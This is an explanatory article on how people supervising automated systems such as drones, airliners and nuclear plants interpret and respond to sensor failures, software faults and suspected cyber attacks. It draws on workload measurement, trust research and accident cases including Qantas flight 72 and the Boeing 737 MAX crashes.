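# How sensor failures, software faults and suspected cyber attacks affect people who supervise autonomous systems

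## What supervising an autonomous system involves

In supervisory control, automation does the moment-to-moment work while a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when necessary. Airline crews work this way for much of a flight, as do people who supervise drones, automated vehicles and chemical plants, and people who give a software agent a job and check on it occasionally. A strange reading is hard for all of them to interpret, because a broken sensor, faulty software and a deliberate attack can look much the same on a screen.

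Researchers have used a simulator to put one operator in charge of six drones. The drones fly themselves between targets, while the operator chooses the targets, steers the drones around hazard areas that appear without notice, and counts road junctions in the images they send back. A map shows each drone's position as reported by its satellite-navigation (GPS) receiver, and a second window shows the view from one drone's camera. Suppose a message warns that drone four may be under attack. The map shows it crossing the shoreline, exactly on course, but its camera shows warehouses and a roundabout, with no water in view.

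The drone's camera does not depend on GPS, so a mismatch between its picture and the map is evidence that something is wrong, but it does little to identify the cause. The GPS receiver may have failed, the map software may be showing an old position, someone may be sending the drone a false signal, or the operator may have misread the landscape.

The operator can follow the automation, leaving drone four on its route and going back to counting junctions. The operator can also check the automation by waiting for a landmark to come into view and comparing the picture with the map, but five other drones fly unwatched in the meantime. A third option is to override the automation and send the drone home, which saves the drone if the attack is real but wastes its mission if it is not. Finally, the operator can switch off the automatic navigation or the detection aid, which is the software that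 warns of possible faults and attacks. After a morning of false alarms, switching off the detection aid is the more tempting choice.

### Less practice and less information

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why a person supervising an automated system is in a worse position than one who has been controlling it by hand. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, those tasks are watching for problems and taking over when they occur.

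Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator can move the output smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while a novice overshoots and oscillates around the target. An experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may have slipped back to the novice's level. Bainbridge concluded that this makes faults harder to diagnose, because an operator who is out of practice and sees the process go wrong after taking control cannot easily tell whether the system is faulty or the last correction was a bad one.

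Supervisors can also lack information. People who control a process manually keep a current picture of it in mind, made up of predictions and decisions they have already worked out. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build that picture. A supervisor who has just been summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time. Distance makes the problem worse. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025) points out that remote operators have limited information and context and so must rely more on the system.

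Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from 1950, held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The supervisor therefore needs an alarm, and somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Automatic control can also compensate for a developing fault until the fault is too large to contain, which produces a silent failure, meaning one that occurs without a warning from the system. The half-hour limit probably does not apply as well to the drone operator, who has plenty to do. That operator is more likely to have trouble dividing attention between one drone and the other five.

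Bainbridge cited a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with computer help than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. She also knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. This is a single anecdote, and she told it to illustrate skill and job satisfaction rather than doubts about the equipment, but operators evidently do sometimes switch off working automation for their own reasons.

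Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) bases its argument on other people's studies, mostly of process plants. Many supervisors at the time had once been manual operators, and she warned that later generations would not have those skills. A drone operator today may never have flown anything by hand. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) still opens with her point that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution becomes.

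### Task load and workload

Task load is the objective amount of work a situation imposes, such as the number of drones to watch. Workload is the mental effort a person experiences in doing that work. An experimenter can set the task load exactly, at three drones or six, but workload also depends on the person and does not always rise and fall with task load. A dull monitoring job with almost nothing to do can feel very demanding, as Hart (2006) noted in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, a survey of 550 studies.

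The usual way to measure workload is to ask. Hart and a colleague, Lowell Staveland, developed the NASA-TLX questionnaire in the 1980s to assess pilots, and despite the words "task load" in its name it measures workload. After a task, the person rates six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Each scale runs from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The simpler "raw" version takes the mean:

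Raw score = (mental + physical + time + performance + effort + frustration) ÷ 6

In the original version, the person also picks the more relevant scale in each of the 15 possible pairs. A scale's weight is the number of times it is picked, from 0 to 5. If the drone operator gives ratings of 80, 10, 70, 40, 75 and 55, in the order of the formula, the raw score is 55. If the same operator ranks mental demand as most relevant, followed by time pressure, effort, performance, frustration and physical demand, the weighted score is 69. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it. Hart found 29 studies that had compared the two versions, and the raw one was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest.

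In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) review the workload questionnaire's use in human–computer interaction. They cite a count of 68 different definitions of mental workload, and evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60. The performance scale runs from good to poor while the other five run from low to high, so a person who did well but mistakenly marks 90 instead of 10 adds 13 points to the raw score. Failing at a task can also make it feel harder. This complicates research on attacks, since an operator who has just lost a drone may report high workload partly because of the loss.

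Hart, who is not a neutral judge of her own scale, concluded that NASA-TLX was easy to use and reliably sensitive to the things experimenters change. Babaei and colleagues ran a validation experiment on computer tasks and found little evidence that it agreed with a rival questionnaire or detected the differences researchers care about. Both agree that a score has no fixed meaning on its own. Hart found no usable "redline" above which workload is too high, and she warned that whatever a person did just before can affect the rating. The scores deserve most weight when the same people rate two conditions of the same experiment, and very little when they are compared between studies.

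A questionnaire at the end of a session also can't isolate the workload during a brief event, such as a minute in which the map and the camera disagreed. Secondary tasks can measure workload closer to the time of the event. In the detection response task, an international standard from driving research, a light or buzzer goes off every three to five seconds and the person presses a button. Slow or missing responses indicate that the main job leaves little spare capacity. The usual scoring, according to *Detection-Response Task*, accepts presses between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the signal. Boehm, Matzke and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*, gave the task to people who were managing the fuel of three, five or seven simulated drones, using a buzzer and a foot pedal. Responses differed between fleet sizes and also changed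 within seconds, depending on what had just happened and how well the operator was keeping track of fuel levels.

The weakness is that the operator now has an extra task. The survey *Human Mental Workload* describes secondary tasks as intrusive enough to affect the main task and sensitive only to large changes in workload. Boehm and colleagues are more optimistic, citing studies in which the detection task did not seriously impair driving. It is less certain that this holds for someone searching a camera image for a landmark. A buzzer may also understate the load of a visual search, because vision draws on partly separate mental resources from hearing or touch.

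Eye tracking does not give the operator an extra task. Pupils widen with mental effort, and a record of gaze shows which window the operator was looking at. However, *A Review of Psychophysiological Measures to Assess Cognitive States in Real-World Driving* stresses that pupils respond far more strongly to light than to thought, and the light reaching an operator's eyes changes with every glance between a dark map and a bright camera view. Emotion, age, poor sleep and caffeine also affect pupil size, according to *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index*. The pupil stops responding once the operator is overloaded, which is when a researcher would most like a reading. Pupil measurements can also differ from questionnaire results. In the office-lighting study *Beyond visual comfort*, people reported higher workload on the hardest task under brighter light, but their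 pupils showed no significant difference between the two light levels.

Other physiological measures include heart rate, skin conductance and the electrical activity of the brain. They provide continuous data without requiring answers from the operator, but heart rate also rises with physical effort, and brain measures that distinguish easy from hard versions of one task seldom do so for another task. Laboratory results may also not apply in the field. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* (Diarra, Theurel and Paty, 2025) cites heart-rate changes of up to 50 per cent in field studies, but no more than 10 per cent in laboratories.

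Boehm and colleagues summarise a driving study that compared three kinds of load measure. The NASA-TLX, a crude questionnaire, did best at distinguishing easy conditions from hard ones, although it could not have shown when in the drive the load peaked. Its partial eta squared was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for a detection task and 0.33 for a brain measure. This statistic, which has a maximum of 1, is roughly the share of variation that the difference in load accounts for once other factors are set aside. Diarra and colleagues report that no single method is generally accepted and that many researchers advise combining them.

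### Trust, reliance and warnings

Trust is the attitude that automation will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the automation's output or leaving it in control. Researchers can record the two separately, as Rindfuss and colleagues did in an experiment where twelve people worked with a simulated system that judged whether satellite data showed troop movements. The system was right 67 per cent of the time in some sessions and 84 per cent in others, and nobody told the participants which. They reported their trust on a slider. For any judgement, they could open the evidence behind it and press a button to agree or disagree, or leave it alone and spend the time on a second task.

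The slider records an attitude and the buttons record behaviour. Rindfuss and colleagues caution that workload, fatigue and awareness of the situation also affect what people do, so one can't be reliably inferred from the other. The drone operator may accept a position report without trusting it because there is no time to check, and on a quiet day may check a report that seems sound.

Supervisors can depend on a detection aid in two ways. Compliance means acting on an alarm when it sounds, and reliance on silence means assuming all is well while no alarm sounds. The aid can be right or wrong whether or not an alarm sounds, which gives four outcomes.

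| | A fault or attack is present | Nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The aid gives a warning** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The aid gives no warning** | Miss | Correct rejection |

An aid's alarms can deserve very different treatment from its silence. Suppose that a fleet flies for 1,000 hours and that a fault or attack occurs in 10 of them. The aid catches 9 and misses 1. It also gives a false alarm in about 5 per cent of the 990 normal hours, or roughly 50 times. The operator therefore hears 59 alarms, of which only 9, or about 15 per cent, are real. A fault or attack occurs in only one of the 941 hours without an alarm. It is therefore reasonable for the operator to doubt each alarm and worry little when there is none, even though "catches 90 per cent of attacks" suggests that the alarms should be obeyed.

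Over-reliance means accepting the automation's output, or leaving it in control, more than its dependability justifies. Under-reliance means rejecting, rechecking or switching off automation that was dependable enough to leave alone. Calibrated reliance varies with how dependable the automation is in the current situation. An operator whose reliance is calibrated can still sometimes be wrong. For example, someone who checks all 59 alarms and finds nothing behind 50 of them has wasted some effort, but checking was still the sensible policy if a check takes a minute and a drone is expensive.

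How far an operator should trust a system depends on the situation, especially when an attack is possible. A year of accurate GPS positions is a good reason to trust GPS in ordinary conditions, but a much weaker one when somebody may be feeding the receiver false signals. The operator may then become suspicious. Suspicion is temporary uncertainty about possible malicious intent, during which a person withholds judgement while looking for explanations. It differs from low trust because an operator can have little trust in a worn-out sensor without suspecting anyone.

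For drone four, the chain starts with a cue, which is anything the operator can perceive that bears on the state of the system. Here, the cue is the sight of warehouses where there should be sea. The next step is diagnosis, which means deciding whether the cause is a bad receiver, bad software or an attacker. Diagnosis adds to the operator's workload while the other drones still need steering. The operator's conclusion, or failure to reach one, then changes their trust in the position report and may raise suspicion. Trust, suspicion and the time available all affect reliance, which is the choice to follow, check, override or switch off the system. The drone may be saved or lost, or the mission may be abandoned needlessly. Later steps in the chain can also affect earlier ones. A busy operator may cut the diagnosis short, and a needlessly abandoned mission makes the next warning easier to ignore.

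## What operators see when a sensor fails, software misbehaves or an attack is under way

The operator who saw warehouses where drone four's map showed sea had only one cue, which could have had several causes. The cause partly determines what else the operator sees. Some failures come with an alert and a checklist. Others show up only as a disagreement between two readings, and a capable attacker may be able to make the readings agree.

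Pilots whose aircraft has a hydraulic leak get a lot of help. *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (Gontar, Homans and colleagues, 2018) describes an alert for low pressure, perhaps followed by one for low fluid. Some aircraft also list the effects on the rest of the flight, such as slower-moving flaps, so the crew can prepare for them. During a cyber attack, by contrast, pilots don't know whether to believe their instruments, whether their checklists apply or whether another problem is about to follow. If they follow the checklists automatically, an attacker who knows the procedures may be able to exploit that.

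Gontar and colleagues treat technical malfunctions as a single group, but a broken sensor and faulty software can also look different to the operator. A broken sensor's readings tend to differ from those of other sensors that measure the same thing. Faulty software can respond wrongly to correct readings, and it may report no fault because it is running as written.

| | Broken sensor | Faulty software | Attack |
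|---|---|---|---|
| **Does the system announce it?** | Often, if the equipment tests for that kind of failure | Often not, if the designers did not foresee the problem | Usually not, unless a detection aid picks it up |
| **Do readings contradict each other?** | Usually, if an independent sensor measures the same thing | Sometimes; the readings may be right and the behaviour wrong | It depends on how many displays the attacker can alter |
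| **Is there a checklist?** | Usually | Only for problems that somebody has already met or foreseen | Rarely one written for operators |
| **Will the problem stay confined?** | Often, although one sensor may feed several systems | It may recur whenever the same conditions do | The operator cannot tell |
| **Can the operator believe the displays?** | Yes, apart from those the sensor feeds | Yes, apart from those the software feeds | Only those the attacker cannot reach, and the operator may not know which they are |

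These are only tendencies, and some attacks look exactly like a broken sensor. A GPS receiver that accepts a false signal is working properly, so testing it would not reveal the problem.

### Clear cues and prescribed responses

Judith Orasanu and colleagues published the cue-clarity model in 1993 to explain how the available cues and responses affect pilots' decisions. Gontar and colleagues describe its two dimensions in their summary. The first, cue clarity, is how plainly a cue points to one cause. A low-pressure warning for a named hydraulic system is clear, while advice to expect weather changes along the route is ambiguous. The second is whether the pilot has one prescribed response, several or none.

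In *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, Orasanu and Martin (1998) call the corresponding decisions rule-based, choice and creative. A pilot who recognises icing makes a rule-based decision, because the condition has a single prescribed response. Picking an alternative airport is a choice decision, since one may have better repair facilities and another better connections for passengers. In a creative decision, the crew has to invent a response, perhaps by analogy with a similar problem. Orasanu and Martin suggest that creative decisions may be the hardest because the situation offers the least support.

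A hydraulic leak gives clear cues and has one prescribed response. A drifting sensor is ambiguous at first, because a slow change in its reading may be real, and several responses may seem to fit. Once the operator has identified the faulty instrument, usually the only response left is to use a different source. A suspected attack combines ambiguous cues with no prescribed response, and looking for more evidence helps less than usual because the new evidence may also be false. The model implies that this combination creates the most workload, and Gontar and colleagues went on to measure that workload in a flight simulator.

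Ambiguous cues also make it easier to carry on as before. Orasanu and Martin examined 37 accidents that US investigators had attributed to crew behaviour. In 25, the crew had made a tactical decision error, often by continuing with the original plan when conditions called for a change. They suggest that crews need substantial evidence before they abandon a plan, and that unclear cues make a costly step such as diverting harder to justify. Because they studied only accidents, they could not say how often crews who made similar decisions landed safely. The drone operator has a similar incentive to leave drone four on its route.

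### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, twice pitched nose-down without any command from the pilots. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, most of them when the first pitch-down threw people around the cabin. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that faulty sensor data, combined with a limitation in the flight-control software, caused the pitch-downs.

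The aircraft had three units that each supplied its airspeed, altitude and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). One unit began to send brief false values, or spikes, probably because its processor sometimes gave one measurement's value the label of another. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the flight-control computers normally averaged the angle of attack from two of the units and used the third as a check. If either of the two values differed too much from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This method was generally very effective, but it could not handle several spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

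The crew could see very little of this. According to the ATSB's full investigation report, the autopilot disconnected two seconds after the first false data. Within another five seconds, caution messages began to appear, each with a chime. The pilots heard stall warnings, which normally mean that the wing is close to losing lift, and warnings that the aircraft was flying too fast. The airspeed and altitude on the captain's display fluctuated, while the first officer's display and the standby instruments stayed steady. Since nothing else suggested a stall or excessive speed, the captain stopped relying on his own display and flew by the others.

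The fault messages were less useful than this comparison. One correctly reported a fault in the part of the unit that senses the aircraft's motion, but the unit sent out its false airspeed and angle of attack as valid data, with no message to the crew. None of the messages required urgent action or mentioned the flight controls. Two minutes into the problem, the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon while the captain was having the first officer called back from a rest break to help with the diagnosis. The captain pulled back on the control stick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. A milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, while the crew were working through the messages.

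New messages kept arriving at the top of the list, and the crew could neither clear them nor silence the warnings. They decided the message system was not giving useful advice and called the airline's maintenance staff by satellite phone. The staff noticed that the fault messages had one sensor unit in common, but the staff also had conflicting information about the elevators, which control pitch. They suggested that the crew might switch off one of the flight-control computers. The crew did, but the messages and warnings continued. The sensor unit would have kept malfunctioning until someone shut it down, but Airbus issued a procedure for this failure only after the accident.

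The crew landed without knowing what had gone wrong. They had identified instruments they could trust, assumed the aircraft might pitch down again, and diverted to Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport. The ATSB called their response timely and appropriate. After a three-year investigation, it could not establish what had triggered the sensor fault. It considered a software bug, a hardware fault and electromagnetic interference, including from a naval communication station near Learmonth, and found all of these unlikely. It could not confirm or rule out that a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip.

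The captain of flight 72 was right to doubt his stall warnings, but the crew of a Virgin A320 wrongly dismissed one in 2015. Shortly after take-off they received an alert that could mean either the airspeed or the angle-of-attack readings disagreed, according to Australian Aviation's *Airbus updates A320 flight warning system after 2015 Virgin A320 incident* (2019). Higher-priority engine messages pushed the alert down the list, and the busy crew took about eight minutes to deal with it. By then the airspeed readings agreed again, so the crew concluded that the problem must be the angle of attack. The procedure for that fault warned of false stall alarms. The ATSB found that the crew dismissed a real stall warning as false during the approach. If they had read the alert while the airspeeds still disagreed, they would have had the evidence to diagnose it correctly.

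### The Boeing 737 MAX

Bad readings from a single sensor also preceded the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights the left angle-of-attack sensor read much too high, which activated software called MCAS. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. Pilots could stop MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel, but it started again five seconds later if the reading was still high.

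The same bad reading made the captain's control column shake, which is a stall warning, and set off alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings differed. The pilots had to recognise the stabiliser problem while several other alerts were active and decide which procedure to carry out first. Boeing had expected them to treat it as a runaway stabiliser, for which the standard response includes using two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim.

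The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had arrived at that expectation. Its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), describes simulator tests in which the stabiliser moved as MCAS would have moved it. The tests did not simulate the failed sensor or the shaking column and disagreement alerts it caused, so the simulator pilots had a much clearer cue than the pilots in the accidents. Boeing assumed a crew would readily recognise the problem, act immediately and follow the memorised procedure. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

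Three crews faced the real failure, and each responded differently. The first crew flew the Lion Air aircraft on the trip before the accident. After countering several nose-down movements, the pilots noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain used the cutout switches. He turned the trim back on, saw the problem return, and switched the trim off again. The crew worked through three checklists and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. On the next flight, a different crew countered more than 20 automatic movements over six minutes but did not fully counter the last few.

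The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that the switches were no longer in cutout about half a minute before the crash. Four months before the crash, the FAA had ordered the flight manual changed to describe the effects of a bad angle-of-attack reading and emphasise leaving the switches in cutout. The crew therefore had a prescribed response, but carrying it out was harder than Boeing had assumed.

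The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. It based its findings on preliminary accident reports and acknowledged that training, design and previous experience also affect what pilots do. Evidence from three flights is not enough to separate those influences from the effect of the alerts. It does show that the way an aircraft presents a failure can make the standard procedure for it hard to choose. The NTSB saw a similarity with Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its airspeed probes became blocked. French investigators had found that the sequence of failure messages did not help the crew diagnose the problem quickly.

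### Displays that look normal

The captain of flight 72 could find out which display was wrong because the instruments contradicted each other. Mosier argues in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that pilots of highly automated aircraft have to judge mainly by coherence, meaning whether the available information fits together, and that this requires analysis more than intuition. An attacker who controls all the displays can defeat that check by making false information fit together.

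The best-known example is Stuxnet, a malicious program that took control of uranium-enrichment centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility while the control-room displays continued to show normal operation. Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019), in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, consider the false displays crucial to the attack, because operators who see nothing wrong have no reason to intervene. To operators, such an attack is a silent failure with no contradictory readings. To discover it, they need information that does not pass through the affected system, such as an analogue gauge, a report from a colleague beside the machine or, for drone four, the camera.

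Adams and colleagues tested what happens when only some displays are false. Two licensed operators worked in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room while the simulated plant lost coolant, and in some scenarios certain indicators falsely showed normal conditions. The operators, helped by automatic safety systems, kept the reactor core cooled every time. They noticed that some indicators did not respond as expected to their actions, and after one scenario they joked that it could be a cyber attack. They said an operator's job is to follow the procedures until the plant is stable and diagnose the problem later. On the first day they had tried to work out what was wrong, but afterwards they went back to following procedures.

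This was a pilot study with a single crew, who completed the accurate-display scenarios first, while they were still learning to use the simulator. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how often false displays would mislead operators. They do suggest that a good emergency procedure can protect a plant even when nobody has diagnosed the cause, provided the procedure does not depend entirely on the false readings.

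Other operators describe the same priorities. Nystad (2023), in *The operator's role in cybersecurity*, reports interviews with 20 nuclear operators and managers from four crews in the United States and Sweden. Every crew would investigate an abnormal reading, but most would first assume a technical failure. They had no operator-level procedures for an attack and expected to use existing procedures to make the plant safe before trying to diagnose the problem. Two crews thought that simultaneous failures in unrelated systems would suggest something other than a mechanical fault. That seems reasonable, but systems that look unrelated to the operator may share a source of data. The pilots of flight 72 had problems with flight controls, satellite navigation, cabin pressure and automatic brakes, although nobody had attacked the aircraft.

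Nystad also describes a simulator study in which eight nuclear operators dealt with failures that could have been technical or malicious. Before the last two of four runs, the experimenters warned them of a possible cyber incident. Three operators raised security concerns, four times in all, always after the warning. With so few people the result is only suggestive, but it fits a model of deception detection that Gontar and colleagues discuss. In that model, a person first notices a mismatch, then thinks of possible explanations and tests them, so someone who never thinks of an attack cannot test for one.

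Five Norwegian air traffic controllers were similarly slow to consider an attack in an online exercise. They first saw one aircraft with inaccurate data, and then three with obviously wrong altitudes. Nystad reports that they did not suspect an attack until the final scenario, in which aircraft jumped back to earlier positions, a duplicate appeared, and the intruders eventually displayed a message and an image on the radar picture. The controllers then understood that somebody meant harm, and they tried to make it possible for the aircraft to land without their help.

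An attack can be hard to identify even when people expect one. *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats* (Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight Swedish controllers, who were briefed on six kinds of simulated attack before the first measured run. They gained points for correct identifications and lost points for wrong answers and omissions. Every controller scored below zero in both measured runs. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average confidence that they had picked out the malicious aircraft was 1.0 in the first run and 1.9 in the second. The scores probably understate what controllers could do at their own desks, because the scoring was severe, the controllers had to type instructions they would normally give by radio, and one of them said that the equipment at work makes it possible to tell a pilot's error from an attack.

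### Estimating the odds of an attack

Operators who assume a technical failure first are usually right, because faults are much more common than attacks. Bayes' rule shows how far a cue should change that assumption. In its odds form, the rule is:

Odds of attack after the cue = odds of attack before the cue × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the cue during an attack divided by the probability of seeing it during a fault. A ratio of 1 means the cue does not help distinguish an attack from a fault.

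Take an invented example. Suppose that drone faults occur once in 1,000 flying hours and attacks once in 100,000, and that the operator knows one of them has happened. Before looking at any further evidence, the odds of an attack are 1 to 100. The operator then sees a cue that is five times likelier during an attack than during a fault, perhaps a position that moves smoothly away from the true one. The calculation is:

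1/100 × 5 = 1/20

Odds of 1 to 20 mean one attack for every 20 faults, or a probability of 1/21, which is about 5 per cent. The cue favours an attack, yet a fault is still by far the likelier explanation. Now suppose that a separate detection aid gives a warning with a likelihood ratio of 20:

1/20 × 20 = 1

The odds are now even, so the probability of an attack is 50 per cent.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent given the cause. If the detection aid gives its warning because it has registered the same drifting position, the operator would be counting one piece of evidence twice. The ratio of 20 also has to compare the probability of a warning during an attack with its probability during a fault. An aid that goes off whenever two position readings disagree may be very good at distinguishing trouble from normal flight, but it would respond to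 a broken receiver as readily as to an attacker, so its likelihood ratio for attack versus fault would be close to 1.

Real operators rarely know the rates they would need. According to the ATSB, the sensor failure on flight 72 has occurred three times in more than 128 million hours of operation, including once after the accident. The manufacturer's safety analysis had not identified this failure as a possibility. Attack rates are even harder to estimate. In 2018, Gontar and colleagues knew of no significant attack on a civil aircraft, and a record without attacks can only put an upper limit on the rate. Some attacks may also have been mistaken for unexplained faults.

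An average attack rate would be of limited use in any case, because attackers choose their targets. A drone near a battlefield faces a different risk from one inspecting crops. If attacks in the invented example occurred once in 10,000 hours, the same two pieces of evidence would give a probability of attack of about 91 per cent. If they occurred once in a million hours, it would be about 9 per cent. The likelihood ratios are also uncertain. Estimating them requires examples of attacks, and an attacker who knows how operators tell attacks from faults will try to make an attack look like a fault.

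## How working out the cause adds to workload

Operators who cannot quantify the likelihood of an attack must still decide what is wrong, usually while doing the rest of their job.

### From mismatch to verdict

Gontar and colleagues use a model of deception detection from Stefano Grazioli, an information systems researcher. In this model, a person notices a mismatch (activation), thinks of explanations (hypothesis generation), tests each one (evaluation) and combines those that pass into a verdict on whether the information is deceptive (global assessment).

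The operator starts looking for a cause when drone four shows buildings where there should be sea. Some explanations are easy to test. If the map is slow to update, the drone's symbol should soon jump to catch up, and if the operator misread the landscape, the next landmark should match the map. Telling a failed receiver from a false signal is harder, because both can make the map wrong in the same way. The operator may have to decide while both explanations still fit.

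Grazioli (1998), in *Errors in Detecting Financial Deception*, counted the mistakes that 18 bank loan officers made at each step. Each officer thought aloud while assessing a company that wanted to borrow $5 million. Unknown to the officers, all the companies had falsified their accounts, and only four officers recognised the deception. The officers missed or quickly dismissed the false items on 24 of 48 occasions. They had 24 opportunities to make an error at each later step. On 15 of these they found an innocent explanation for a false item, either accepting the figure as true or treating it as a sign of a struggling business. Nobody who suspected the right manipulation later rejected the idea, but on eight occasions officers ignored their own earlier explanations when giving the final rating.

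The officers who succeeded differed from those who failed only in the second step, generating hypotheses. They made 0.18 errors per opportunity in that step, compared with 0.91 for the others. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because nobody can report a deception they have not thought of. Four successes are also very few to generalise from.

Grazioli (2004), in *Where did they go wrong?*, later got a different result with 80 business students, who visited either a real commercial website or a copy containing six deceptive features, such as forged endorsements. Prompting the students to consider deception helped only a little. Their skill at evaluating that possibility mattered much more.

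Gontar and colleagues cite the 2004 paper but treat thinking of an attack as the key step, which is closer to the 1998 result. Both findings could be right. The loan officers had no hint that anything was false, so many never had a suspicion to test. Once people suspect something, their ability to test that suspicion starts to matter. If so, a warning of a possible attack gives an operator an explanation but leaves most of the diagnosis to do.

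Grazioli studied why people fail to detect deception, not how much effort the attempt takes. The loan officers in the study had no time limit and nothing else to monitor. A supervisor has to go through the same steps while other work is waiting.

### What diagnosis takes from monitoring

The four steps probably compete with monitoring to different degrees. Noticing a mismatch is part of monitoring, because an operator who watches a system properly already compares its readings with what they expect. Gontar and colleagues give the example of a pilot who compares forward speed with rate of descent to check the angle of an approach. Thinking of explanations takes memory and concentration, so a pilot may keep looking at the instruments without taking much in. Testing the explanations competes most directly with monitoring, because it usually means looking at one display instead of another.

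Suppose the drone operator normally checks six drones in turn for 10 seconds each, leaving 50 seconds between looks at any one drone. If the operator spends an extra 40 seconds comparing drone four's camera with the map, the gap for each of the other five grows to 90 seconds. If a hazard area appears early in that gap, a drone could enter it before the operator sees it.

Scanning can break down in two ways, according to cockpit research that Gontar and colleagues cite. Attention may narrow to the few displays that seem relevant, which researchers call attentional tunnelling, or the search may become excessive and inefficient. An operator who has no way to test which of the remaining explanations is right could easily fall into the second pattern, rechecking the same screens without learning anything new.

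Drivers' attention can narrow in a similar way even without an attack. Ban and Jeon, in *Investigating drivers' responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks*, summarise a 2019 simulator study by Louw and others in which a car's automation stopped working without asking the driver to take over. The first time, drivers stared at the part of the instrument panel where the failure showed and were slow to look back at the road. With repeated failures, they spread their attention more evenly. In a 2023 study by Payre and others, a ransom demand appeared on the car's screen, and some drivers looked at it for more than 12 seconds, long enough for a car at 55 miles an hour to travel almost 300 metres.

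### A false beacon reading near Munich

Gontar and colleagues measured workload, trust, gaze and decisions in the same flight-simulator experiment. They recruited 22 male pilots and told them the study was about cockpit design. They excluded one pilot who did not meet the entry requirements and lost some data to technical problems, which left 21 pilots for the analysis of decisions, 20 for workload and trust, and 19 for gaze.

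The pilots flew an approach to Munich by hand, with the autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected to keep them busy. They had to turn left 3.8 nautical miles before reaching a radio beacon. For pilots in the attack group, the needle that pointed to the beacon suddenly swung 180 degrees when they were still 8 nautical miles away. A needle normally does this when an aircraft passes over a beacon, so it looked as if they had missed their turn. The researchers meant the problem to be manageable, and pilots could use other beacons or descend below the cloud to see where they were.

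Each pilot made two test flights, separated by ordinary ones. On one of the two, an air traffic controller said that the aircraft might be under a cyber attack that had compromised its systems, and banned further radio contact for security reasons. For one group of pilots this was a false alarm, because they never experienced an attack. The warning was deliberately vague and referred to the aircraft, although the simulated attack was on the ground beacon, so even pilots who were correctly warned of an attack could have started their search in the wrong place.

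After each flight, the pilots completed the raw version of NASA-TLX. An approach counted as failed if the pilot turned before the correct point.

| Condition | Mean workload (0–100) | Share of gaze on navigation instruments | Failed approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no warning | 24.1 | 27% | 0 of 11 |
| No attack, false warning | 37.0 | 23% | 3 of 11 |
| Attack, with warning | 41.7 | 39% | 3 of 10 |
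| Attack, no warning | 48.9 | 47% | 6 of 10 |

An unwarned attack roughly doubled workload compared with an ordinary flight. A false warning alone added about 13 points, although every instrument was working. Gontar and colleagues suggest that the pilots kept checking until they had ruled out an attack, and the radio ban prevented them from asking the controller what was supposed to be wrong. Among pilots who had received the warning, the difference in workload between those who were attacked and those who were not was small and not statistically significant.

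Pilots also rated their trust in the aircraft's systems on a scale from 1 to 7. On flights without a warning, the mean was 5.49 in the group not under attack and 3.95 in the attack group. The warning had no significant effect on trust. The attack group gave lower ratings even though nothing on board the aircraft was faulty, but the pilots had no way of knowing that.

An eye tracker recorded where the pilots looked in the 25 seconds after the attack began. On ordinary flights, they directed about 60 per cent of their gaze at the basic flight instruments, which show speed, altitude and the aircraft's attitude. That share fell to about 35 per cent during an unwarned attack, and to 39 per cent when pilots in the other group received the false warning. Gontar and colleagues see a risk of attentional tunnelling, in which pilots become so occupied by the problem that they neglect the instruments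 they need to fly safely.

That interpretation goes further than the data. The needle was a navigation instrument, and looking at it more was a sensible way to find out what it meant. The navigation group also included the heading indicators, which pilots use in a turn, and more than half of the pilots who faced the attack without a warning turned at once. The researchers judged performance only by where the pilots turned, so they cannot show that looking elsewhere made anyone lose control of speed or height.

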